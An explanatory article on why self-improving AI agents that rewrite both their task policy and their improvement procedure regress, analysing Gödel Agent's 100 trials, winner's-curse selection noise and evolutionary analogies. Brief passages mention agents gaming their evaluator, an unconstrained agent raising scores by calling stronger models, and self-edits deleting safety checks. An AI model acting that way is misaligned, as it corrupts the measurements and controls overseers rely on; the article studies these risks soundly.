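# Performance regression in AI systems that rewrite both their task policy and their improvement procedure

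## What does the system rewrite, and what counts as a regression?

A self-improving AI agent is a program that changes its own prompts, code or tools to do better at some task, then keeps running with those changes. Some of these agents also change the part of themselves that makes the changes. Agents that do this often get worse before they get better, and some end up worse than they started. Programmers call it a regression when a new version of a program does worse than the old one. The term also applies to these agents, though they write their own new versions.

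Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code and instructions that turn a model that only produces text into an agent. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and Σ is the harness. The survey calls the harness the scaffold and divides it into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. It counts only lasting changes as self-improvement, such as a rewritten prompt template, and excludes temporary ones, such as a longer chat history.

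A self-improving agent's harness contains a task policy and an improvement procedure. The task policy solves the assigned task. It might include the prompt that gives the model a maths problem and the code that reads off the answer. The improvement procedure decides what to edit in the agent, how to test the edit and what to try next. A self-edit is a single change to either or both, and it turns a parent agent into a child agent. An optimisation trial is one complete run of self-edits and evaluations from a fixed starting agent. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the two parts the task agent and the meta agent, while *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) uses "policy" for everything in the learner that can change, including the learning rule.

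### Three types of agent

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that rewrites its own running code, and its notation separates these systems most clearly. In this notation, π is the task policy, E is the environment (for instance, a maths problem with a known answer) and U is a utility function that takes an environment and a policy and returns a score r.

A hand-designed agent has one π and keeps it, whatever r turns out to be. In a meta-learning optimised agent, a fixed procedure I updates the policy after each score:

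π(t+1) = I(π(t), r(t)), where r(t) = U(E, π(t))

If people wrote I to read the wrong answers and reword the prompt, it will still be doing exactly that thirty steps later. In a self-referential agent the procedure carries a time index as well:

π(t+1), I(t+1) = I(t)[π(t), I(t), r(t), g], where again r(t) = U(E, π(t))

The extra term g is the high-level goal, such as solving the problems with the highest accuracy. I(t) takes itself as one of its inputs and produces its successor, which makes the next edit.

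U takes only the policy as input, so r(t) measures how well π(t) solves tasks and does not score the improvement procedure I(t) directly. A fault in I(t) shows up only later, in the policies it produces.

Yin and colleagues start their agent with a simple improvement procedure, I, in which a language model picks a sequence of actions and a second function carries them out. The four essential actions are reading the agent's own code, testing its current policy, rewriting the policy or the procedure, and calling the whole routine again. All of this happens in the memory of a running Python program.

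Some systems don't fit neatly into one type. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025 that edits its own code, gets better at editing as it gets better at coding, but a fixed, handwritten step still determines what it tries to improve. Zhang and colleagues designed Hyperagents to make that step editable too. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which the same outer agent proposed all 99 rewrites of a research agent in the main run. Despite the paper's title, I is fixed in the notation above. A regression in AIDE² is therefore evidence about bad edits to a task policy, and much weaker evidence about what happens when the improvement procedure itself breaks.

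The idea is far older than language models. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*, Schmidhuber (1987) argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies that solve it. In the 1990s he and his co-workers used a "success-story algorithm", which let a learner modify its own way of learning and from time to time undid modifications that had not sped up its long-run reward. This is an early example of rollback, which means discarding a self-edit and returning to an earlier version. The Gödel machine (2003) rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, instead of checking it empirically. Zhang and colleagues call that approach impractical, and systems built on language models have gone back to testing. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) traces this line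 of work through STOP (2023), which improves the harness around a fixed model, to Gödel Agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE².

### One self-edit, followed through

In this example, an agent solves school maths problems. The scores are invented, but the edits resemble ones that Yin and colleagues recorded. The starting task policy is a single prompt with instructions to reason step by step and give an answer. The improvement procedure runs the policy on 128 questions, gives the language model the latest wrong answers, prompts it for a code change and applies that change. The starting agent gets 38 of the 128 questions right.

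The agent now changes both its task policy and its improvement procedure in a single self-edit. In the task policy, it rewrites the prompt to have the model verify each step, and adds code that draws five answers and returns the most common one. In the improvement procedure, it now keeps a library of all past failures instead of looking only at the latest errors. It sorts these failures by type and aims the next edit at the largest group.

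The child scores 31, worse than its parent. The longer prompt has made the model's answers wordier. It answers "12 apples" where the marking code expects "12", so the code marks correctly reasoned answers wrong. But the system now uses the new improvement procedure, which sorts the failures, finds that most are formatting errors, and adds a line to the prompt requiring an integer. The next child scores 60.

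Suppose the sorting code had a bug and labelled every failure "arithmetic". The child would still score 31, because the bug does not affect the task policy, but the next two edits would both target arithmetic. The same drop in score can come before a recovery or a long decline, and we cannot tell which from the score at that point. In an agent with a fixed I, a long decline cannot start this way, because no self-edit can introduce a bug into the procedure.

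In practice, edits go beyond changes in wording. By the sixth iteration of one trial, Yin and colleagues' agent had replaced its prompt with a small program that picked the numbers out of a maths question, looked for words such as "total" or "times", and returned 0 if it found none.

### What stays fixed

Even the most self-referential of these systems keeps some parts fixed. In the main Hyperagents experiments, the agent can edit its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow, but not the underlying model, the evaluator, the task data, the number of iterations or the rule that picks parents. Zhang and colleagues say they fixed these parts for safety, to prevent the agent from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. An agent that could edit the evaluator could raise its score without solving any tasks.

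Comparability matters just as much when reading the results. When Yin and colleagues lifted all constraints on their agent, its accuracy on MGSM, a set of multilingual maths questions, was 90.6% instead of 64.2%, mainly because the agent had begun using stronger models for help. The higher score therefore doesn't establish that the agent's design had improved.

Weights usually stay frozen because changing them takes more resources than editing the harness, and Ren and colleagues note that harness edits are also faster and easier to reverse. *SIA* (2026), however, describes a system that updates both its harness and its weights. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, the model writes the changes to its own weights, subject to a fixed outside check on problems it never sees.

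The evaluator can test each child only on a small sample of tasks, because every child needs a fresh evaluation and each evaluation costs money. Yin and colleagues used 128 maths questions for feedback during the trial and 800 for the final test. Their final score of 64.2% had a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3.4 points. With 128 questions, the interval would be roughly plus or minus 8 points. Some of that uncertainty cancels when parent and child answer the same questions, but a drop of three or four correct answers may still be due to chance.

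Skipping tests to save resources can also exaggerate a drop in performance. In the coding experiments of Zhang and colleagues, an agent must solve more than four of ten initial tasks to attempt the other fifty, and otherwise scores zero on all fifty. A child only slightly weaker than its parent can therefore score much lower.

Besides these scores, an evaluation needs held-out tasks, which are not used to propose edits or to select among them. For paper review, where the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper, Zhang and colleagues use three sets of 100 papers. The agent can use its results on the training papers as feedback, and results on the validation papers influence which agents become parents. The test papers are used only at the end, so they are the only ones strictly held out. Srikanth and colleagues use the term more loosely, calling their private scores held-out because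 the agent under test never sees them. Those scores decide which rewrites survive, so only the four outside benchmarks, which had no influence on the run, are strictly held out.

Systems differ in what they do with a child that performs worse. Hyperagents archives every child that runs, and later edits can branch from the archived versions. It favours parents that score well and have few children so far. AIDE² always edits the best version to date, so it doesn't build on worse candidates. Gödel Agent works on a single running program. Its instructions are to backtrack if a bug persists, so the agent decides whether to roll back.

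### Five outcomes under one name

"Regression" can mean at least five different things in this literature, and they call for different evidence.

A temporary drop is a fall in score during a trial from which the trial may recover. In one Hyperagents run on paper review, the agent recorded such a drop in its stored notes. Version 64 judged 61% of papers correctly, while version 66 judged only 52% correctly and accepted 94% of papers. The agent attributed the drop to an over-correction in version 65. The next edit added explicit grounds for rejection and a rule to reject borderline papers, with a target of 62–64% accuracy.

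A final regression is a trial that ends with a worse score than the starting agent. Yin and colleagues report temporary drops in 92% of 100 trials and final regressions in 14%, so a temporary drop is a poor predictor of a final regression. Whether a trial ends in one depends heavily on which version it returns. AIDE² returns the version with the highest grade, and the starting agent is among the candidates, so the grade cannot end lower than it began. A final regression could appear only on tasks not used for grading.

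In a crash, the self-edit leaves code that no longer works. A system that keeps its earlier versions loses only one child. AIDE², for example, gives buggy proposals no grade and moves on. In Gödel Agent, a crash can end the trial. This happened in 4% of cases, typically after the agent had edited the code that runs its own improvement. A system's viability is the share of its attempted self-edits that yield a working agent. Some failures that look like total incompetence are closer to a crash. The starting agent in Hyperagents scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, which Zhang and colleagues rightly call an interface failure.

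A system can also get worse at tasks outside the test. The final version of AIDE², from step 85, had the highest selection grade of the run, yet an earlier version from step 47 beat it on two of the four outside benchmarks, machine-learning engineering and weather forecasting. The regression was mild, since both versions beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks and were nearly identical on weather forecasting, but no one could have detected it from the selection grade.

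The ability to improve further is the hardest loss to see, because an agent can solve as many tasks as before and still have become worse at editing itself. To measure this ability separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. They hold the improvement procedure fixed, let it generate up to k new task agents, choose the best on validation tasks, and record how far its test score exceeds the starting agent's. If a child has a lower imp@k than its parent on the same starting agent and task, its improvement procedure has regressed, even if its own task score has risen. Most trials report only the task score. Yin and colleagues warn that an agent's own edits may make it so complicated that it can no longer understand its code, but they do not say at what point this would happen.

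## What happened in the 100 Gödel Agent optimisation trials?

The figures of 92% and 14% come from a single robustness test, in which Yin and colleagues ran Gödel Agent through 100 optimisation trials on the maths benchmark MGSM and counted how many went wrong in each of three ways. They first released the work in October 2024 and published it in July 2025 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting. The percentages are easy to misread, partly because of how the agent works and partly because the write-up of the test is very short.

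### A program that patches itself while it runs

Python keeps functions in memory as ordinary objects, so a running program can read a function and replace it (monkey patching). The next call runs the new code without a restart. Gödel Agent can do this to the function that answers maths questions and to the functions that decide what to change.

In each round, the starting improvement procedure works through a list of actions drawn from four basic ones: inspect, interact (which scores the task policy), update and continue. The continue action makes the process recursive by starting each new round inside the previous one. The update action can overwrite the memory that holds the improvement procedure, so a round may run on a different procedure from the one that launched it.

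In Yin and colleagues' pseudocode, the update step replaces the old code with the new, and no step compares their scores and rejects the worse version. When the recursion ends, the pseudocode returns the current policy, which may not be the best one the trial produced. Any caution has to come from the language model, which has a standing prompt to analyse before acting, backtrack from persistent bugs, leave function interfaces unchanged, and try other methods if performance doesn't improve.

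At the time of one recorded analysis, the task policy was answering 45% of its validation questions correctly with a single call to a language model. The agent attributed the errors to the rule that forced every answer into an integer, some skipped reasoning steps, and ambiguity in the non-English questions. It planned to translate those questions first and add a second pass to check the reasoning. These ideas are sensible, but translation can also garble a question that the model would have understood in the original language.

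Yin and colleagues also print three policies from one MGSM trial, but not their scores. The keyword program from the sixth iteration searched only for English words such as "total", while MGSM's questions are in many languages, so it is unlikely to have scored well. By the fourteenth iteration, the agent was using GPT-3.5 again, now as a "solution auditor". By the twentieth, the prompt included worked examples with answers such as 20 and 15 but no questions, and a code comment described the design as a "rabbit-proof syntax tactline". These later policies do not clearly show steady refinement.

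### The three counts

All the trials started from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step. The table gives the counts, with a 95% Wilson interval for each. The intervals are calculated from the counts and do not appear in the paper.

| Event | Trials out of 100 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| The trial terminated unexpectedly | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| The score dropped during the trial | 92 | 85.0% to 95.9% |
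| The trial ended below the initial policy | 14 | 8.5% to 22.1% |

A Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit an observed count reasonably well. For an observed share p in n trials, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

This interval method works better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when a share is close to 0 or 100%. With n = 100 the intervals are wide, so a repeat of the same test that found 10 or 20 final regressions would not contradict the original 14. The intervals also cover only chance variation within this one set-up, so they can't be applied to other tasks or other models.

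Terminations were rare because of the error handler. When an action fails, the agent skips the remaining actions in its list and carries the error message into the next time step. This works well for a bug in the task policy. But the next time step calls the improvement procedure, and if the bug is in that procedure, the agent may have no working code left to fix it. This would explain why terminations typically followed edits to the improvement procedure, though there were only four such trials, so "typically" might mean three of them.

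The three counts add up to 110, so some trials must be counted more than once. A trial cannot finish below its starting score without dropping at some point, so most or all of the 14 final regressions are presumably among the 92 trials with a drop. The label "temporary drop" is therefore slightly misleading, since some of these trials never recovered. If all 14 are among the 92, 78 trials dropped but still finished at or above the initial policy's score.

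### Why 92% is less alarming than it sounds

The 92% is the share of trials in which the score fell at least once. Each trial contains many edits, so a long trial is likely to include a drop even when each edit is fairly unlikely to cause one.

Suppose a trial has 30 steps and each has an independent 8% chance of lowering the score. The chance of a trial having no drops is 0.92^30, or about 8%, so about 92% of trials have at least one drop, even though the average trial has only two or three. Yin and colleagues describe another MGSM run, which they plotted, as having "occasional temporary dips", and that description is compatible with 92% of trials having at least one drop.

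The 8% figure depends heavily on the number of steps per trial. Yin and colleagues capped the main experiments at thirty iterations and ran six trials per benchmark, but they do not state how long the 100 robustness trials were. With ten steps per trial, the same 92% would imply a 22% chance of a drop at each step, and with six steps about 34%. The agent also chooses when to test itself, so a trial may contain fewer scores than iterations. Real steps are not independent either, since a bad edit to the improvement procedure makes the following edits worse too. The 8% only illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate of the agent's error rate.

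Some of the drops may not be regressions. The best MGSM policy that the agent found draws its answers with some randomness, so its score can vary slightly between runs of the same test. If a trial only retested one such policy without changing it, close to half of the comparisons would show a fall, and after ten tests nearly every trial would have recorded one. The 92% of trials with a drop may include some whose only falls were random, depending on how large a fall had to be to count, but Yin and colleagues do not give a threshold. The eight trials with no drop are more surprising. Perhaps they were short, or small falls did not count.

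### What the 14% leaves open

A trial that ends worse than it began is more serious, and the figure for these final regressions doesn't grow with trial length in the same way. But the baseline was low. In the main comparison, chain-of-thought prompting with GPT-3.5 got 28.0% on the MGSM test questions, against 64.2% for the agent's optimised policy. A start that low leaves much more room to improve than to get worse. Final regressions might be more common from a stronger start, where fewer edits can help. The agent's results on Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, hint at this. Stronger starting policies led to smaller gains there, although Yin and colleagues did not count final regressions on that task.

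The comparison with the starting policy also hides drops from a trial's peak. A trial that climbs from 28% to 60% and then falls to 35% counts as a success. The published counts don't show how many trials ended below their own best version. A system can avoid this loss by returning the best version it has found.

Yin and colleagues read the low failure rate as a sign that the agent can change direction or go back to an earlier algorithm when its score declines. On their project page, they say more firmly that "regressions are rolled back". That is hard to reconcile, as a general rule, with the 14% of trials that ended below their starting score. If the agent reliably undid every harmful edit, only a crash or noise in the test could cause such a result. Crashes explain at most four of the 14 trials. Noise could explain a few more, where the score barely moved from the start, but it is unlikely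 to explain all of the remaining ten. The agent probably rolled back only some of its harmful edits. The labels on one plotted Game of 24 trial include a revert, and also a confidence check that the agent later removed.

A fuller report would have settled several other points:

- Yin and colleagues give neither the depth nor the length of the drops. Losing two questions for one step and losing half the score for ten steps look the same in the count.
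- They do not state whether the 14% includes the 4% that terminated. If it does, ten trials ran to their end and finished worse. If it doesn't, 18 trials went badly wrong in one way or the other.
- They do not separate edits to the task policy from edits to the improvement procedure, except in the remark about terminations.
- They do not state whether the final comparison used the questions that the agent had seen during the trial or held-out tasks.

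The most important omission is that the results don't separate edits to the task policy from edits to the improvement procedure. Gödel Agent is interesting because it can rewrite its own improvement procedure, but an agent with a fixed procedure would also write some bad prompts and have some drops in performance. Without that separation, or a matching set of 100 trials with the procedure locked, the test cannot show how much of the regression comes from the agent rewriting its own procedure.

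Trial length affects the 14% as well. In one Game of 24 trial, the agent made six unsuccessful attempts to improve a policy based on a language model. It then discarded that policy and wrote an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle. If the trial had stopped after six iterations, it would have looked like a failure.

### Which parts of the agent hold the score up

Yin and colleagues also removed the agent's initial tools one at a time and measured the result on MGSM. Researchers call this an ablation.

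| Version of the agent | MGSM accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 64.2% | – |
| Without error handling | 49.4% | 14.8 |
| Without thinking before acting | 50.8% | 13.4 |
| Without the tool for running code | 57.1% | 7.1 |
| Without the tool for calling a language model | 60.4% | 3.8 |

Error handling is the most valuable tool. This makes sense because GPT-4o, which wrote the agent's edits to its own code, often introduced errors, and the agent has to survive an error to learn from it. Thinking before acting, which lets the agent write out an analysis and a plan before it changes any code, is almost as valuable. Yin and colleagues conclude on their project page that the agent has to reason about why it failed, and the 13.4-point loss is fair evidence for that.

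The smaller losses are less certain. The full agent's score has a margin of error of 3.4 points, so the difference between two such scores has a margin of nearly 5 points. The 3.8-point loss from removing the tool for calling a language model could therefore be chance. The 7.1-point loss from removing the tool for running code probably isn't, if sampling error is the only source of doubt. Yin and colleagues still describe the effect of both tools as minimal, because the agent can build replacements for them.

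Besides sampling error, the ablated scores are uncertain because trials differ a lot from one another. About one in seven ends below its starting score, so a single unlucky trial could lower an ablated score by many points. Yin and colleagues don't give the number of trials used for each score. They also don't report how often the agent terminated or regressed without its error handler, which would have allowed a direct comparison with the 100 trials. The 4% termination rate applies only to an agent that has the handler, and the rate without it may be much higher.

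### The agent without constraints

The restricted version of the agent could not change which model answered the questions and had no access to the internet. Without those constraints its score rose on the other three main benchmarks as well as on MGSM:

| Benchmark | Restricted | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (maths) | 64.2 | 90.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.9 | 87.9 |
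| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.9 | 55.7 |

Calling stronger models was the main source of the gain. This served the agent's goal of a higher score, but it makes regression harder to detect. Switching to a better model can add more points than a dozen bad edits remove, so a trial that includes such a switch will rarely end below its starting score, however poor its other edits are. Yin and colleagues do not state which version they used for the 100 trials. If it was the unrestricted one, the 14% would understate how often the agent's own redesigns left it worse off.

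### A result from 2024

In these experiments, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote the edits and GPT-3.5 answered the questions. A full set of 30 iterations across the four main benchmarks cost about $15, mostly because of the growing history that the agent carried from step to step. Both models are now far behind the best available, and Yin and colleagues described the agent as not yet stable enough and prone to accumulating errors. The 4%, 92% and 14% are best treated as a historical measurement of one early design on one benchmark. Researchers have since measured later systems in more detail. For example, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) traced individual edits through the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

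## Why can a system that rewrites its own improvement procedure get worse?

The 100 Gödel Agent trials do not show how much of the damage came from edits to the improvement procedure, but there are good reasons to expect such edits to cause more lasting harm than edits to the task policy. Some of the mechanisms below also affect agents with a fixed procedure, but an editable procedure makes them worse.

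### Damage to the procedure shows up late

The score measures only the task policy, so an edit that changes only the improvement procedure does not change the true score. The measured score can change only by chance. If the system keeps any child that scores higher than its parent, whether it keeps this edit depends on chance.

The task score of a coding agent such as the Darwin Gödel Machine is a reasonable proxy for its skill at editing itself, but this does not hold for agents in general. Zhang and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent that gets better at writing poems without necessarily getting better at modifying its own code.

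One faulty improvement procedure also produces many faulty edits. If a bad edit to the task policy lowers the score by 2 points, the score stays 2 points lower until a later edit repairs it. But if a bad edit to the improvement procedure makes every later edit worth 2 points less, the loss grows to 20 points after ten edits.

The damage can grow even faster because the procedure also edits itself. Suppose its first step raises the score by 1 point, but each step reduces the next gain by 0.1 points, perhaps because the procedure keeps adding notes that clutter its own prompt. After ten steps, the score is up by 5.5 points. The score starts to fall only at the twelfth step, although the procedure has been getting worse from the start. After 21 steps, the score is back where it began.

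### Noise lets harmful edits through

Many self-improving systems keep a new version if it beats its parent on a small set of tasks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) works out how measurement error affects this rule. If an edit truly lowers accuracy by 4 points and the test's error has a standard deviation of 4 points, the edit will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain averages about 2 points, even though the edit lowered true accuracy by 4.

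Trying more edits makes it more likely that a harmful one passes. If the procedure proposes four such edits at once, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. The agent then loses an average of 2 points per round while its log records only gains. Hu and Tang prove the general version for systems that draw new test tasks each round and can choose only among equally harmful edits.

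Even when some edits are good, the best-scoring one was probably also lucky, so its score overstates its quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. To measure it, Hu and Tang had small open language models from the Qwen family rewrite their own task instructions, and also scored every candidate on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they revised, depending on the model and task, and rewrites lowered performance on average in every setting.

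When agents are selected using only a few test questions, their scores on those questions can greatly overstate their accuracy on new ones. In a preregistered study by Hu and Tang, the final agents scored 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy when 16 questions were used for selection, and 1 to 5 points above it when 256 were used.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) counted the bad edits that a system accepted. A Qwen model solved maths questions under an editable prompt, and the system kept any edit that raised the score on a fixed set of 40 questions. A separate set of 120 questions showed which accepted edits helped. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so one large improvement was available. The system found it, but 30% to 42% of the edits it accepted brought no gain, and 10% to 33% did harm. In another experiment, no large gain was available and the model's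 answers were partly random. The system still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 points.

That decline may not be typical. Hu and Tang saw a similar one in their exploratory runs, but it did not recur in their pre-registered study. One possible reason is an effect they call lock-in. When an agent that scored well by luck becomes the parent and the system reuses the same questions, every child has to beat an inflated score. This blocks both harmful edits and real improvements. With 16 questions, the measured gains from edits accepted over an already selected parent were 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 points that Hu and Tang's model predicts for fresh questions. The difference fits lock-in, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. A noisy test may therefore leave an agent stuck instead of making it steadily worse.

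Both papers tested edits to task instructions under a fixed improvement procedure. Noise should matter more for edits to the procedure, because their benefit or harm comes mostly later, which leaves little immediate effect to measure.

### A repair in one place breaks something elsewhere

The tasks in a benchmark share one prompt and one body of code, so a line that limits answer length applies to every question, including those that need a long answer. In experiments with small models, He found that repairs aimed at one failure lowered the overall score of instructions that had no planted errors, mostly because they rewrote the line controlling length and format. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, so a run that accepts every working edit can keep changing the system without raising its score.

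The task policy and the improvement procedure may also share code. Suppose both call the language model through the same function, and a self-edit caps the model's replies at 100 words. The maths score rises at once because the answers are now short and easy to mark. But the cap also cuts off the procedure's analysis of its failures, often before it reaches the cause, and this harm appears only in the next few edits.

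### An edit can remove the means of recovery

Code that detects and undoes faults is idle most of the time, so deleting it does not lower the agent's score until the next fault, and may make the agent faster. In one Game of 24 run, Yin and colleagues' agent reworked its own improvement procedure by adding parallel optimisation and a library of error traces, improving its logs and removing redundant code. These changes are sensible, but a safety check that has not triggered for ten steps is easy to mistake for redundant code.

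This problem is easy to detect when the agent crashes, as it did in 4% of the Gödel Agent trials. It is harder to detect when the procedure still runs but no longer compares a child with its parent, or reads an old results file instead of the new one. Python raises no error in either case, so the error handler does not run. The agent could still notice the fault by reading its own code, but the code it uses to do that may be broken too. Recovery is more secure if it depends on code that the agent cannot edit, such as the fixed outer loop that stores old versions in Hyperagents.

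### Two edits compared

A simple example with invented numbers shows how these effects lead a system to choose the wrong edit. The system starts at 50 points, and its improvement procedure adds 1 point per step. It can make one of two self-edits and has no rollback.

Edit A adds 3 points now but changes the later gain to minus 0.5 points per step. The 100-word cap could have this effect. Edit B subtracts 1 point now but raises the later gain to 1.5 points per step. It might split a long prompt into parts that are easier to test separately, but lose a useful example.

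| | Right after the edit | 2 steps later | 5 steps later | 10 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 53 | 52 | 50.5 | 48 |
| No edit | 50 | 52 | 55 | 60 |
| Edit B | 49 | 52 | 56.5 | 64 |

If the system selects edits by immediate score, it picks A and ranks B last, below making no edit. Ten steps later, the order is reversed. A has fallen below the starting score, so the trial is a final regression even though the system chose the edit with the highest immediate score.

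In general, suppose an edit changes the score by d at once and changes the gain per step from g to g′. After t steps, the edited system is ahead of the unedited one if

d + (g′ − g)t > 0.

For A, the left side is 3 − 1.5t, and for B, it is −1 + 0.5t. Both equal zero at t = 2, so ranking the edits correctly in this example requires evaluating them at least three steps ahead.

Rollback would reduce the loss from edit A, but the system would still choose A. Suppose the system discards every child that scores below its parent. After A, the procedure produces only harmful edits, which the system discards, so the score stays at 53 instead of falling to 48. That is still 7 points below the unedited system. The same rule rejects edit B immediately, because B scores 49 and its parent scores 50.

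Judging an edit by its results ten steps later takes more computation, because the system has to run those ten steps. By then, other edits have affected the score too. When Zhang and colleagues chose agents to transfer to a new task, they gave less weight to gains that came many edits later, because these gains are harder to attribute to the original agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure of how an agent's whole line of descendants performs, which Ren and colleagues call clade-level metaproductivity.

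In the model, an edit's immediate and later effects are opposite by assumption, so the model gives no estimate of how often this happens. Such conflicts may be fairly rare in coding, where the task and the self-edits use the same skills. They should be more common where the task and the self-edits need different skills.

### Step sizes that shrink too fast

Researchers encountered this problem decades before language models, in programs called evolution strategies. A simple evolution strategy keeps one candidate solution, usually a list of numbers, makes random changes to it, and keeps the changed version if it is better. The typical size of the changes, called the step size, plays the role of the improvement procedure. Large steps help the program find new regions, while small steps help it settle on the best point.

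In the 1970s, Ingo Rechenberg let the program adjust its own step size. The step size grew if more than one-fifth of recent changes were improvements and shrank if fewer were. Hans-Paul Schwefel then stored the step size in each candidate alongside the solution, so that both changed and underwent selection together. These programs often found good solutions quickly, but it was unclear whether they would always find the best one.

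*Self-Adaptation and Global Convergence* (Rudolph, 1999) shows that a program that adjusts its own step size can fail to find the lowest point of a function. In its example, the function has two valleys separated by a hill, and the program starts at the bottom of the shallower one. Small steps lead uphill, so the program rejects them. It can improve only by jumping across the hill in one step. After each failed jump, the program shrinks its step size by a constant factor, which makes the next jump less likely to reach the other side.

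Whether the program ever escapes depends on how fast its chance of success falls. Suppose the first jump has a 10% chance and each failure halves it. Even over infinitely many attempts, the chances add up to only 10% + 5% + 2.5% + … = 20%, so the program has at least an 80% chance of staying in the wrong valley forever. It would eventually escape if the chance stayed at 10%, or even if the chance on attempt k were 10% divided by k, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The usual rule shrinks the steps so quickly that the sum of the chances stays finite.

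Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, extended the proof from one dimension to many. The problem remains even if the program makes several attempts per round or draws its changes from a Cauchy distribution, which produces very large jumps more often than the usual bell curve. Another version of the method has a related fault, which Omeradzic and Beyer later traced, in *Bias in Standard Self-Adaptive Evolution Strategies*, to a bias in how the program randomly varies its own step size. On functions with very many valleys, this bias can halt the adaptation before the program reaches the best point.

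Rudolph's program never accepts a worse solution, so its score never falls, but it loses its ability to improve. Checking every child against its parent does not prevent this.

The result proves only that this failure is possible, and Rudolph did not take it as a reason to abandon self-adjusting steps. A program with fixed steps may be certain to find the best point eventually but take impractically long. Running the program several times reduces the risk of failure. If each run fails 30% of the time, five independent runs all fail about 0.2% of the time. The 2001 paper suggests mixing in occasional changes drawn from a fixed distribution that the program cannot alter. This keeps the chance of a long jump from shrinking to zero and takes little extra computation.

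### Mutation rates in digital organisms

Rudolph's step size follows a rule that people wrote. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested what happens when selection alone sets the mutation rate. They used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Each population had 3,600 programs, each with a genome of 100 instructions. Programs that could perform certain logic functions ran faster and so reproduced faster.

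Clune and colleagues let populations evolve for about 15,000 generations at 15 fixed mutation rates. The best rate was about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation. They then let each organism inherit its own mutation rate, which could change slightly from parent to offspring.

The evolved rates ended far below the best one, whether the populations started above it or below it. In populations that started with a high rate, the rate fell past the best value. Their final fitness averaged 4.61 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, against 14.45 at the best fixed rate, a difference of nearly ten orders of magnitude. Populations that started with a low rate reached only 1.23.

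To find out why, Clune and colleagues had two groups of organisms compete. The groups were identical except that one had the best long-term mutation rate and the other did not mutate at all. In all 50 runs, the organisms that could not mutate wiped out the others in fewer than 40 generations. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so a high rate does harm in every generation, while a useful mutation may take a long time to appear. Like the system that picks edit A, selection favoured the immediate advantage, even though the organisms that had it could no longer adapt.

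Clune and colleagues suspected that a rugged fitness landscape was responsible. Biologists picture fitness as a landscape, with good designs on the peaks and bad ones in the valleys. On a rugged landscape, a population on a low peak has to cross a valley of worse designs to reach a higher peak. In a simpler version of Avida, the researchers varied the width of the valley. With no valley or a narrow one, the populations evolved nearly the best mutation rate and did slightly better than populations fixed at the best rate. With wider valleys, the best rate rose but the evolved rate fell.

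The wait for a useful mutation affected which mutation rate won. In one test on a landscape with a wide valley, a group with the best rate competed against a group with a quarter of that rate. The group with the best rate took over in 149 of 250 runs. When the researchers started one of its members on the far side of the valley, the group took over in 242. The decline in mutation rate also reinforces itself, because a lower rate means a longer wait for the next useful mutation, which gives an even lower rate time to spread.

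The result held when Clune and colleagues changed the starting organism, the environment and the way mutation rates varied. The rates still ended up too low in a variant where the mutation rate also governed how often the rate itself changed, much as an editable improvement procedure governs its own edits.

Selection can favor higher mutation rates. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes Earl and Deem's simulation of protein evolution, in which larger mutations won out when the fitness landscape shifted quickly or by a lot. The best amount of change depends on the circumstances, so a system that tunes itself to present conditions can be badly tuned for later ones.

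Digital organisms are an imperfect comparison for AI agents because they mutate blindly, while a language model can read its own code and predict what an edit will do. The model could in principle choose edit B for its predicted benefit. But if the system keeps edits based on their immediate score, it will still discard B.

### Why some drops are worth accepting

A system can guard against regression by rejecting every edit that lowers its score, but if there are many local optima, it can get stuck at the first one it reaches. In the two-edit model, a system that follows this rule rejects edit B and has 60 points after ten steps instead of 64. This loss is hard to notice because the score rises the whole time.

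A robotics task in Hyperagents gives an example of such a trap. The agent writes a reward function, which scores a simulated four-legged robot's behavior during training, and the goal is to raise the robot's body as high as possible. Standing tall is a decent solution, but jumping is better, and no small adjustment to standing tall turns it into a jump. Hyperagents almost always got the robot to jump, while a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that Zhang and colleagues had adapted to the task by hand often got it only to stand. This shows that a system can get stuck on a decent solution, but not that Hyperagents went through lower scores to reach the better one.

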